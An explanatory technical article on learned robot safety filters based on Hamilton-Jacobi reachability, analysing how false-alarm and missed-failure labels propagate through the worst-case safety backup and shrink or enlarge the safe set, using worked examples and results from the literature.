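# How errors in failure labels spread through worst-case safety backups

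## The safety backup and the labels it starts from

A safety filter is a program that runs alongside a robot's main controller, checks each action the controller proposes, and substitutes a safer one when the proposal would lead to trouble. This requires working out which situations the robot can still get out of. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, does this by starting from the outcomes a designer wants to avoid and working backwards to find every situation in which they have become unavoidable. Recent versions run the calculation on images from the robot's cameras, and labels define the outcomes to avoid. A person or another program marks certain images as failures and the rest as acceptable, and some of those labels will be wrong.

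### States, failures and margins

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, gave a robot arm the task of picking up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The *state* s is everything that affects what happens next: the pose of the arm, the tilt of the bag, and the position and speed of the sweets. An *action* a is a small movement of the gripper. The *dynamics* f give the next state, f(s, a).

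The *failure set* contains the states in which the failure has already happened, here those with sweets on the table. A *margin function* ℓ gives each state a number, negative for failure states and positive for all others. When the failure is a collision, engineers usually take ℓ to be the distance to the obstacle, counted as negative inside it. There is no equally obvious formula for a spill, so labels are needed.

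Two more sets depend on the dynamics as well as on ℓ. The *safe set* contains the states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. All other states are *doomed*, meaning that every sequence of actions from them ends in failure. The control literature calls the set of doomed states the backward reachable tube, and *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines it the same way.

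### Running the backup by hand

The safety value V(s) is the worst margin the robot will meet from s onwards if it acts as well as it can:

V(s) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ], with s₀ = s.

The worst margin over the whole future is the smaller of two numbers, the margin now and the worst margin from the next state on. So V satisfies

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

This is the *safety backup*. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, adds up rewards over time. The safety backup keeps only the minimum, so later successes cannot make up for a failure.

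This example is a chain of five states. In s₁ the gripper holds the closed end of the bag, in s₂ it starts to pull up, in s₃ the sweets are sliding, in s₄ they have reached the opening, and in s₅ they are on the table, where they stay. For now, each state leads only to the next, and ℓ is +1 everywhere except at s₅, where it is −1. V starts equal to ℓ, and each update recomputes V at all five states from the row above.

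| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (V = ℓ) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Update 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Update 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Update 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Update 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first update, V(s₄) becomes min{+1, −1} = −1. The −1 then moves back one state per update without shrinking. It reaches s₁ in the fourth update, and a fifth changes nothing.

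If the robot can also lower the bag back onto the table in s₂ and leave it there, in a resting state with margin +1, then V(s₂) = min{+1, max(−1, +1)} = +1, because the maximum picks the better action. V(s₁) stays at +1 as well, so the negative value spreads back only as far as s₃. States s₃ and s₄ are doomed, although nothing has spilled in either, while s₁ and s₂ are safe.

In these calculations, the backup only selects among margins with minima and maxima, so V at any state equals ℓ, and has the same sign, either at that state or at one the robot can reach from it. The backup has no averaging step that could reduce the effect of a wrong margin.

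The result also depends on the starting values. If V had started at −5 everywhere, every update would have left it at −5, because −5 is smaller than any margin in the chain. The equation therefore has more than one solution, which is partly why learned versions add a discount factor.

The five-state table is a toy version of what Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does for real systems. In continuous time, the recursion becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman partial differential equation. The theory also allows for an adversary, such as wind, that pushes the system towards failure. The traditional method lays a grid over the state space and updates every grid point. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that practitioners have managed this for systems with at most six dimensions, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of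 dimensions. A six-dimensional grid with 100 points per axis has a trillion points.

Reinforcement learning avoids the grid by training a neural network to approximate V on sampled states. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, showed how to do this with a discounted form of the backup and tested it on simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

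### Failed already, or bound to fail

The gap between s₃ and s₅ is the reason for computing V. A detector that recognises spills raises an alarm only at s₅, which is too late to help.

Nakamura and colleagues measured such a gap in a simulation where a robot arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. They replayed a sequence of actions known to end badly. Their failure detector flagged only the last frame, at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The learned V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks had just begun to tip. Both are right, because the detector identifies failures that have already happened, while V identifies states from which failure can no longer be avoided. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, call a state "instantaneously safe" if it merely lies outside the failure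 set.

A filter puts V to use by looking one step ahead. In s₂ the value is +1, so the robot is still safe, but pulling on leads to s₃, where the value is −1. The filter therefore checks the state that the proposed action leads to:

- if V(f(s, a)) > ε, it lets the action through;
- otherwise it takes over and applies the action with the highest V(f(s, a)), which in s₂ means lowering the bag.

The threshold ε can be zero in theory, but engineers set it higher in practice to leave room for numerical error and delay. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in the block simulation and 0.3 on the real arm. Other filters take over differently. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) samples a batch of candidate actions and, among those that pass the test, chooses the one closest to the controller's proposed action.

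### From labelled images to a filter

For a real bag of sweets, the robot has no list of states and no formula for f, only camera images and readings of its own joints. The *latent safety filter* of Nakamura and colleagues builds substitutes for the list and the formula from recorded data, in four stages.

The first is a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe next. Its encoder compresses the images into a list of numbers called the latent, z, which stands in for the state. Another part stands in for the dynamics by predicting the next latent from the current one and an action. For the bag, the team recorded 1,300 trajectories with two cameras at 15 frames per second: 1,000 of random motion, 150 in which the arm grasped the bag without a spill, and 150 in which it picked the bag up and spilled.

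The lead author then labelled the recordings by hand, marking the frame in each where the constraint violation began. Everything before that frame counted as safe and everything after it as failure. This took about two and a half hours, or roughly seven seconds per trajectory. The method is quick because one judgement labels a whole recording, but this also means that one misplaced mark mislabels a run of frames. At 15 frames per second, marking the spill half a second early labels seven or eight harmless frames as failures.

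In the third stage, the team trained a small network, the *failure classifier*, to reproduce the labels from the latent. It outputs one number, which becomes ℓ. Training penalises the classifier only when an image labelled safe scores below some positive constant δ or an image labelled failure scores above −δ. The sign of ℓ is right wherever the classifier is right, but ℓ is no longer a distance to anything, and the team squashed it further before the next stage.

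Last, reinforcement learning runs the safety backup inside the world model, so no real bag is at risk. The program simulates the results of various actions, reads off ℓ along the way, and learns V and a policy that keeps V as high as possible. On hardware, a controller that the team had deliberately trained on bad grasps spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs on its own and in 4 of 15 with the resulting safety filter. In three of those four runs, only a single sweet spilled.

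Later work keeps this recipe but changes parts of it. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the same sequence, with a classifier trained on failure-labelled observations serving as ℓ and reinforcement learning on the world model producing V. The labels can come from many sources. In Nakamura and colleagues' block simulation, the simulator labelled a red block as fallen once it leaned to within 1 radian of the ground plane. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, used an infrared camera to label a pan of wax as overheated above an average of 72 °C, and in a pouring task they labelled it a failure when more than five grains of rice had visibly left the bottle. Tabbara and colleagues describe asking a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, whether a scene violates a rule written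 in plain English. The answer becomes a constant, negative for "yes" and positive for "no", which can serve directly as ℓ.

"Unsafe" labels can also differ in meaning. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) labels an action by whether a fixed backup controller still recovers after it. Those labels already take the future into account, whereas the labels in the bag experiment describe only the present, and the safety backup is used to account for what happens later.

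That division of labour makes the present-tense labels very influential. Once the classifier exists, the reinforcement learning stage never uses the recordings' labels again, and it has no other source of information about what a spill is. If ℓ is negative at some latent, the backup treats that latent as a failure and works out everything that leads to it. If ℓ is positive at a real spill, the backup does not count it as a failure to avoid. Nakamura and colleagues describe the filter's assurance as relative to the data behind the world model and the classifier, and they leave to future work how errors in one learned component affect the final safety assurance.

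### Two kinds of wrong label

A *false alarm label* marks a state as a failure when no failure has happened, as when a red reflection on the table looks like a fallen sweet. A *missed failure* is a failure state that is labelled acceptable, as when a sweet has rolled behind the bag where neither camera can see it.

The classifier sits between the annotator and the backup, so labeling errors don't always match errors in ℓ. One wrong label may not affect the classifier's output if hundreds of similar images are labeled correctly, and the classifier may also misclassify images that the annotator labeled correctly. The backup depends only on the sign and size of ℓ, so for the backup an error is a wrong sign in ℓ, whatever its source.

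Labelling s₄ acceptable is correct, because the sweets are at the opening but have not fallen yet. They will certainly fall, and the backup is the step that identifies s₄ as a state from which failure is unavoidable.

Most papers would call these errors false positives and false negatives, but the field has not agreed on what "positive" means. For Tonkens and colleagues, a false positive is a state that the value function calls safe although the system cannot be kept safe from there. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies safety values to humanoid robots, uses the term for the same dangerous error. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), a false positive is a warning issued when the system is safe, which is at worst an inconvenience. *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018) likewise counts a state as positive if it leads to a violation, so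 it calls false negatives the most serious errors.

The meaning of "false positive" can change even within a paper. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) first uses the term for familiar situations that a detector wrongly flags as unfamiliar, which makes the filter too cautious. In a later figure caption, a higher false positive rate means that the filter classifies more unsafe states as safe.

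Nakamura and colleagues avoid the problem by writing "false safe" and "false unsafe". In a simulated driving task with a known exact solution, their learned V was false safe on 0.3% of states and false unsafe on 2.1%. Those figures, like most of the definitions above, measure errors in the finished value function, not in the labels. The two error rates can differ widely. In the first version of the chain, for example, a single failure label decided the sign of V at all five states.

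Papers also differ in their sign conventions. Ganai et al. and *λ-Reachability* both write failure as positive and take a maximum over time instead of a minimum. Flipping the sign of their margin and value functions gives the convention used for the bag.

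## Which errors in the margin function matter

A single wrong sign in the margin function can empty the safe set or change nothing. Here ℓ is the correct margin function, ℓ̂ is the one the classifier supplies, and V and V̂ are the values that the safety backup computes from ℓ and ℓ̂ respectively. Much of the difference in effect follows from the definition of V by short proofs.

### The direction of the error

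The dynamics and the actions determine which states the robot passes through, and ℓ is used only to score the resulting trajectory. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) makes this separation explicit. It first scores each trajectory, here by its smallest margin, and then has the controller and any disturbance compete over that score.

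If ℓ̂ ≤ ℓ at every state, then the smallest ℓ̂ along any trajectory is no larger than the smallest ℓ. This minimum is the trajectory's score, so the best score the robot can get is no higher under ℓ̂ than under ℓ, and V̂ ≤ V everywhere. This order property holds with or without a disturbance.

A false alarm label lowers ℓ, so false alarms alone can only shrink the safe set. Missed failures raise ℓ, so alone they can only enlarge it. A classifier that makes both errors gives a V̂ between the values that each type of error would produce alone.

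The two errors do not have to cancel. In the bag-of-sweets example, the robot can reach a resting state from s₂ by lowering the bag. If the classifier marks that resting state as a failure and misses the spill at s₅, the backup gives −1 to the resting state and +1 to every other state, so the filter blocks lowering the bag and lets the robot pull until the sweets fall out.

Errors in the starting values matter less than errors in the margin function. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) starts the backup from an old solution to save computation. It proves that the backup ends at or below the correct V from any starting guess, and exactly at the correct V if the guess is at or above it. The backup therefore corrects an over-optimistic start, but it does not correct an over-optimistic margin, because every update uses the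 margin ℓ again.

### The size of the error

Adding a constant to ℓ at every state adds the same constant to every minimum and maximum in the backup, and so to V. Let e be the largest gap between ℓ̂ and ℓ at any state. Then ℓ − e ≤ ℓ̂ ≤ ℓ + e everywhere, and the order property gives

V − e ≤ V̂ ≤ V + e.

The largest error in V is at most the largest error in ℓ, however long the robot runs. Learned filters use a discounted backup, which takes a weighted average of ℓ and the ordinary update. The weights sum to 1, so a constant passes through unchanged and the bound survives. (A neural network that only approximates V adds errors of its own.)

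Summed costs behave differently. In ordinary reinforcement learning, as Ganai and colleagues define it, the value is an expected sum in which an event t steps ahead has weight γᵗ. The discount factor γ is a number below 1. If every cost is too high by e, the total is too high by

e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.995, an error of 0.01 per step adds up to an error of 2 in the discounted total, 200 times as large, but stays at 0.01 in the safety backup. Part of this growth is only a change of units, since the range of possible totals grows by the same factor. The growth does harm when a designer caps the total cost at a fixed budget.

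The bound is useful when errors are small. V̂ has the right sign wherever V is more than e from zero, so if a distance sensor is off by at most 2 cm, only states with values within 2 cm of zero could get the wrong sign. A filter with a threshold of at least e will also block every action that leads to a doomed state.

If ℓ is +1 on acceptable states and −1 on failures, a single flipped label makes e equal to 2, the largest possible error. V and V̂ both lie between −1 and +1, so they can never differ by more than 2, and the bound rules out no possible value of V.

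Real classifiers come close to this. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, squash the classifier's output into the range from −1 to +1 with a tanh function, because the discounted equation needs a bounded margin. Their baseline classifier aims for scores of at least 0.75 on safe images and at most −0.75 on failures, which squashing turns into ±0.64. An image on the wrong side by that much has an error of at least 1.27 on a scale of length 2. (The same paper bounds the slope of V by that of ℓ, which is a different kind of guarantee.)

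The bound depends on the worst state, so one confident mistake is enough to make it uninformative, even if the classifier is highly accurate. In the same paper's simulated driving task, the baseline classifier misclassified about 3% of the states encountered, with 2.5% false alarms and 0.63% missed failures.

"No amplification" also doesn't apply to average error. In the six-state bag example, flipping only the resting state's label makes the backup give V̂(s₂) = min{+1, max(−1, −1)} = −1, and the value of s₁ then becomes −1 too. The safe set should contain s₁, s₂ and the resting state, but it is now empty. The largest error is 2 in both ℓ and V, as the bound requires, but the average error is 2/6 in ℓ and 6/6 in V. The average error in V would be higher still with more states upstream of s₂ that had no other way out, since each of them would flip too.

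The same mistake would matter much less in a sum. With γ = 0.995 and costs between −1 and +1, totals range from −200 to +200, and a cost that is wrong by 2 on a single visit changes the total by at most 2. Sums accumulate small errors but dilute an isolated large one. A minimum does not accumulate small errors, but it also does not dilute a large one, which is a problem for binary labels because their errors are isolated and large.

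### Labels that come too early

Some flipped labels are harmless. Let F be the true failure set, D the set of doomed states, and F̂ the labelled failure set. If F̂ contains all of F, and every other state in F̂ belongs to D, then the backup returns exactly the correct safe set.

The order property proves one half, since extra failure labels cannot make a doomed state look safe. For the other half, from any state that is truly safe, some sequence of actions avoids F forever. Every state along the way is also safe, because the rest of the sequence still avoids F. None of those states is in D, so none is in F̂, and the same actions avoid the labelled failures as well.

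Some errors in the margin function change neither the sign nor the size of the safety values. If ℓ̂ lies between V and ℓ at every state, V̂ equals V. Because ℓ̂ ≤ ℓ, the order property gives V̂ ≤ V. When the robot starts at s and takes the best actions, V never falls from one step to the next. Because ℓ̂ ≥ V, the robot then never meets an ℓ̂ below V(s), so V̂ ≥ V.

An annotator who marks the spill slightly early makes this kind of error. A failure label on s₃ or s₄ is false, because nothing has fallen yet, but the backup would have given both states −1 anyway.

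| States the annotator marks as failures | Safe set the backup returns |
|---|---|
| s₅ (correct) | s₁, s₂, resting state |
| s₄, s₅ | s₁, s₂, resting state |
| s₃, s₄, s₅ | s₁, s₂, resting state |
| s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅ | resting state only |

The last row shows an error that the backup does not tolerate. The robot could still have lowered the bag in s₂, so the label there is a false alarm on a safe state. A false alarm always gets the state itself classified as unsafe, because V̂ can never exceed ℓ̂ and so must be negative there. In this example, s₁ is wrongly classified as unsafe as well.

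The timing of a failure label can sometimes vary by many steps without changing the safe set. In the block-lifting simulation, the learned V turned negative 14 steps before the detector recognised the failure. If that V was right, an annotator could have marked the failure anywhere in between. But annotators cannot see where this window begins. A frame that looks like a certain failure to a person may be one from which the arm can still recover, depending on how fast it moves.

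### What safe demonstrations reveal

Labels of this kind can also be produced without an annotator. Inverse constraint learning infers what an expert is avoiding from demonstrations without failures. It assumes the expert's goal is known and looks for behaviour that would have served that goal better but that the expert never chose. For example, if a driver goes around a tree when the straight path is shorter, the method can infer that the driver is avoiding something on that path.

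*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that the method recovers the doomed states, D, rather than the tree, F. An expert who never hits the tree never enters a doomed state either, since every path from there ends in the tree. The problems of avoiding F and avoiding D therefore have the same solutions, so safe demonstrations are consistent with either constraint.

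The main theorem adds a learner that pursues the goal without constraints and acts randomly enough to visit every state. A classifier then compares the learner's states with the expert's. Its ideal score at a state is the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's. This score is infinite throughout D, which the expert never visits, and finite everywhere else, because the theorem assumes the expert sometimes visits every state outside D.

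Qadri and colleagues tested this on a simulated car with a circular obstacle of radius 1. The agile version of the car could change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5, and the sluggish version by up to 0.7. They trained on about 200 demonstrations for each, using the algorithm from *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), and computed the true doomed sets on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 points. The inferred constraints resembled the doomed sets, and the sluggish car's was larger. The agile car's doomed set was hardly bigger than the obstacle, which may be why earlier researchers working with agile systems thought the method recovered the failure set.

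This is one three-dimensional system, and the match was approximate. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to thin coverage by the experts. Coverage matters because, in the proof, a safe state that no expert visits also gets an infinite score. Yang and Sibai (2025) report this problem in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. Their simplest robot can stop at once, so its only doomed states are inside the obstacle. But the experts had stayed fairly close to the obstacle, and the learned constraint also marked the empty space further out as unsafe. The harmlessness result does not cover these false alarms on safe states.

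Yang and Sibai also measured the performance drop from inferred labels by training barrier functions, which are related to the safety value function, once on inferred labels and once on correct ones. Labels of this kind already account for the future, so no safety backup runs afterwards.

| Task | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, correct labels | Success, inferred labels | Success, correct labels |
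|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Simulated car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The quadrotor has six state dimensions, the most of the four. Part of its gap comes from a shortcut in training. Without the shortcut, collisions fell to 9.3%, which is still six times the rate with correct labels.

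### The same labels on another robot

Unlike the failure set F, the doomed set D depends on the robot's dynamics, so a failure label on a doomed state is harmless only for a robot that is also doomed there.

Suppose two cars each drive straight at a wall at 10 m/s and can only brake. Stopping distance is v²/2b, where v is speed and b is deceleration, so the first car, with b = 5 m/s², needs 10 m, and the second, with b = 8 m/s², needs 6.25 m. Demonstrations from the first car yield a failure label at 8 m from the wall. The label changes nothing for that car, because it can't stop from there anyway. But the second car could still stop, so the label is a false alarm for it, and the backup will treat the labelled state as a collision and start braking before the car reaches it.

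Labels from the better brakes do no harm when used for the weaker brakes. They mark only states within 6.25 m, all of which are doomed for the weaker brakes too, and the backup adds the remaining doomed states. Qadri and colleagues accept this when the demonstrating robot is so agile that its doomed set equals F, but they argue that labels from a moderately agile robot would make a sluggish one too cautious. That does not follow, because they assume the moderate robot's doomed set contains F and lies inside the sluggish robot's. This is the condition for harmless labels, so the backup returns the sluggish robot's safe set exactly.

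They propose recovering F by collecting demonstrations under several dynamics and keeping only the states that every inferred constraint marks. For the two cars, this leaves the 6.25 m zone, which is still not the wall itself but is good enough for any car that brakes no better than the best demonstrator.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a compatible result by a different method. A hard constraint inferred in one environment still blocks every state and action that violates the constraint in both the old environment and the new one. The paper's guarantee that the resulting behaviour is also close to optimal requires the two environments to have similar dynamics. When the dynamics are not similar, one would expect unneeded caution.

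Errors in a model of the dynamics can also cause errors in the labels. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) learns the dynamics from safe demonstrations, uses the learned model to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward, and treats those as evidence of what the expert was avoiding. This method needs no data from crashes. But if the model predicts a rewarding shortcut that the real robot could never have taken, the fact that the expert didn't take it is not evidence that it was unsafe, and the method may label acceptable states as failures.

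## How a false alarm label shrinks the safe set

A false alarm on a safe state always removes that state from the safe set. Whether it also removes other states depends on what else the robot could do in the states that lead to it. Below, a state is *flagged* if it has a failure label and *lost* if the backup gives it a negative value.

### The every-action rule

Take margins of +1 and −1. At an unflagged state ℓ is +1, so the safety backup reduces to

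V(s) = maxₐ V(f(s, a)).

A state's backed-up value is −1 only if every action leads to a state with value −1. So a state upstream of a false alarm stays in the safe set if at least one of its actions leads to a state that is still in the set.

In the bag example, the robot in s₂ could keep pulling, which ends in a spill, or lower the bag onto the table. Suppose it could also lower the bag onto a tray, so that s₂ has two safe actions. The correct safe set is then s₁, s₂, the table and the tray.

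| False alarm on | States lost | Safe states left |
|---|---|---|
| table | table | s₁, s₂, tray |
| s₁ | s₁ | s₂, table, tray |
| s₂ | s₁, s₂ | table, tray |
| table and tray | all four | none |

A false alarm on the table removes one state from the safe set when the tray is available, but it empties the set when the tray is not. State s₂ is a bottleneck for s₁ because the robot has to pass through it. Flagging s₁ does almost no harm, because no state comes before it and a filter that tests only the next state would still let the robot move on to s₂.

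In this undiscounted backup, a false alarm at a bottleneck a thousand steps ahead does the same damage as one at the next step. Latent safety filters usually train on a discounted version, such as the one in *When World Models Lie*, and the discounting limits how far back each label has an effect.

Computer scientists know the same rule from *safety games*, in which two players move a token around a graph. The controller tries to keep the token off certain bad states, and the environment tries to force it onto one. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer, 2014) describes the standard solution, which starts with the set of bad states. Each round adds every controller state whose moves all lead into the set and every environment state with at least one move into it, until a round adds nothing. The final set is the *attractor* of the bad states, and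 the controller can win from every state outside it.

With margins of ±1, the safety backup is this computation. After n updates, the negative states are those from which failure will come within n steps whatever the controller does. If there is no environment player, only the every-move half of the rule remains, and *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) calls the resulting set the "universal attractor".

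Geeraerts and colleagues illustrate their method with a game that also shows the effect a false alarm can have. Two players take turns moving one or two balls from a heap of eight into an urn, and whoever moves the last ball loses. The first player can always win by bringing the number of balls in the urn to one, then four, then seven on successive turns.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags the position in which the first player has just brought the urn to four. From two or three balls, the first player's only other move was already a losing one, so both of those positions are now lost. The position with one ball is then lost too, because the opponent can only bring the urn to two or three. The starting position is lost as a result, so one wrong label has removed every winning position before it. Flagging four balls with the first player to move would have changed nothing, because that position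 is already lost.

An efficient way to compute the attractor also measures how fragile each state is. In *Games on Graphs*, Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues (2023) present an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of moves in the graph. For each state of the player who is trying to stay out, it counts the moves that lead into the attractor, and it adds the state to the attractor when all available moves lead there. Subtracting the count from the number of available moves gives the number of safe exits left. If a state has only one, a single false alarm label on the state that exit leads to is enough to pull it into the attractor.

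### Scattered false alarms

To find how much of the safe set remains at a given error rate, suppose that the environment contains no real failures, so every state lost from the safe set is lost to a labeling error. The classifier flags each state as a failure with probability p, independently of the others, and a state has the same label at every visit. The backups are undiscounted, so the results below are upper limits for discounted backups.

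In an endless one-way corridor, each state has one action, which leads to the next state. A state stays in the safe set only if neither it nor any state ahead of it is flagged. If each state is independently flagged by mistake with probability p, the chance that a stretch of n states has no false alarms is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, that is 37% at 100 states and 0.7% at 500. The chance tends to zero for any p above 0, so every state is lost. If p were one in a million, every state would still be lost, but the nearest false alarm would typically be farther ahead.

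A false alarm can remove an unflagged state from the safe set only if the robot has no action that leaves that state unchanged. If it has one, it can stay safe by staying put. A robot that can stop instantly in a static scene therefore loses only the flagged states. A car at speed can't hold its state until it has braked to a stop, and a robot arm can't while the sweets are sliding.

**A tree with two choices.** Each state has two actions, they lead to different states, and routes never rejoin. Let q be the fraction of states lost. A state is lost if it is flagged, or if it is unflagged and both of its successors are lost:

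q = p + (1 − p)q².

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = p/(1 − p). The backup starts from the labels alone, where q = p, and each update raises q toward the smaller solution. For p = 1%, the sequence goes 1%, 1.0099%, 1.0101% and barely changes after that. Almost all of the lost states were flagged, and only about one state in 10,000 is lost without being flagged.

The smaller solution is p/(1 − p) when p is below 1/2, and everything is lost when p is 1/2 or higher. This threshold is a standard result about random trees. *Galton-Watson games* (Holroyd and Martin, 2019) studies trees in which each position has two onward moves with probability t and none otherwise. An endless route exists with positive probability only if t is above 1/2. A flagged state acts as a dead end in such a tree, so t corresponds to 1 − p.

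Most real systems lie somewhere between the corridor and the tree. A gripper that moves a few millimetres per step reaches nearly the same state whichever way it moves, so for many steps in a row it has only one action in practice. If a randomly chosen fraction c of states have one action and the rest have two, then

q = p + (1 − p)[cq + (1 − c)q²],

and the smaller solution is p/[(1 − p)(1 − c)], or 1 if that expression exceeds 1. At p = 1%, the loss is 2% when half of the states offer a real choice and 10% when a tenth of them do. If only one state in a hundred offers a choice, everything is lost. What matters is how the error rate compares with the frequency of real choices.

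Suppose that an opponent picks one of two outcomes after each action. Robust versions of the backup treat wind or a push as this kind of opponent. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) counts a state as safe only if some policy avoids failure under every disturbance, and it lets the disturbance depend on the action the robot has just chosen.

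An action is now good only if both of its outcomes are, which has probability (1 − q)². A state is lost if it is flagged or if both of its actions are bad:

q = p + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − q)²)².

Write r = 1 − q for the surviving fraction. Then either r = 0 or

1 = (1 − p)(2r − r³).

The maximum of 2r − r³ is about 1.089, at r ≈ 0.816. So a solution with survivors exists only if 1 − p is at least 1/1.089, which means p can be at most about 8.1%.

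| False alarm rate p | Lost in the corridor | Lost in the tree | Lost in the tree with an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 100% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| 8% | 100% | 8.7% | 15.7% |
| 9% | 100% | 9.9% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The opponent makes little difference at low error rates, but at a threshold error rate the share of states lost from the safe set jumps from 18% to 100%. Extrapolating from the loss at a 5% error rate would not predict this jump.

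Holroyd and Martin prove that the same kind of jump occurs in the escape game, where one player tries to keep the game going forever and the other tries to end it. With two moves per position, the first player's chance of escaping drops from 84% to zero when dead ends reach about 5.5% of positions. This threshold is lower than 8.1% because the opponent's positions can be dead ends too.

The two kinds of collapse differ because a lone agent needs only one endless clean path, and the chance of finding one falls gradually to zero. An agent with an opponent needs a branching set of clean positions, with an answer to everything the opponent might do, and such a set can't shrink to a single path before it disappears.

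The 8% threshold is specific to two actions and two outcomes. With two actions, it falls to 3.3% for three outcomes and 0.26% for ten. With ten actions and ten outcomes, it is just under 9%. So the balance between the robot's options and the opponent's matters more than the number of either. In one family of trees that Holroyd and Martin consider, the number of moves follows a geometric distribution. The opponent always wins in these trees, however rare the dead ends are, because making dead ends rarer also gives the opponent more moves.

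An agent may be able to avoid this contest. Holroyd and Martin show that the escaping player has a chance whenever the average number of moves times the share of positions with exactly one move is above 1. The player can then keep steering to positions where the opponent has only one move. Similarly, the robot could prefer actions whose outcome a disturbance can't change, such as setting the bag down.

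Many learned methods leave out the opponent. Ganai and colleagues list seven reachability methods that learn without a model of the dynamics, and five of them handle no disturbance. The plain tree is the closer analogy for those five.

### When errors cluster

The reassuring numbers in the tree column hold only if the errors are independent. If the table and the tray each have a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the classifier has a 0.01% chance of flagging both. But if the false alarms come from a ceiling light reflection that falls on both surfaces, that chance is close to 1%.

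The tree calculation can include this. Suppose that the two successors of a state always get the same label, while labels are otherwise independent. Let u be the chance that an unflagged state is lost. Its successors are both flagged with probability p, and otherwise each is lost with probability u, so

u = p + (1 − p)u².

This is the earlier equation, with the solution u = p/(1 − p), so the total loss is p + (1 − p)u = 2p. At p = 1%, pairing the errors raises the total loss from 1.01% to 2%. The share of states lost without being flagged rises from 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold increase, even though the classifier is just as accurate. If all the states that the robot could reach at a given step shared a label, the tree would behave exactly like the corridor, and every state would be lost at any p above 0.

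Clusters are likely in filters that work from images. Mootz and colleagues note that such a filter receives only the encoder's latent and the proposed action. In their navigation task, a robot pushes a ball past a block, and two scenes can differ only in where the block sits, with the same push dangerous in one and safe in the other. If the encoder maps both scenes to the same latent, the filter has to give the same answer for both and will be wrong about one of them. A filter that rarely accepts a dangerous action will refuse the push in both.

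In a continuous latent space, two transitions rarely have exactly the same latent and action, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells. They define the *overlap* as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If a filter makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded unsafe transitions, it must refuse every cell that contains one, including the safe transitions in that cell. It therefore refuses a share of the safe transitions at least as large as the overlap.

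A trained classifier can do better, because it can separate transitions within a cell. It still can't separate states with identical latents, and it will probably struggle with nearly identical ones, so its false alarms should fall on groups of states with similar latents. The overlap counts refused transitions but not the upstream states that a safety backup would then remove from the safe set. The number of upstream states removed depends on whether the robot's alternatives also have similar latents, as a table and a tray might, or two doorways with the same glossy floor.

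The tree also leaves out routes that rejoin. Two paths around an obstacle usually meet again behind it, and the meeting point is a bottleneck for both. An average error rate doesn't show whether the errors occur at such points. The classifier in the simulated driving task mentioned earlier raised false alarms on 2.5% of the states encountered. Independent errors at that rate would remove 2.6% of the tree's states from the safe set, but a single false alarm across the only gap between two obstacles could remove every state on the near side from which the car can't stop or turn away.

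### A backup with only two values

Everything so far has used only the sign of V. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, build a learning method on that simplification. They set i(s) = 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise, and they learn a function b(s, a) that is 1 if taking action a in state s is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. With s′ = f(s, a), it satisfies

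b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) · min over a′ of b(s′, a′).

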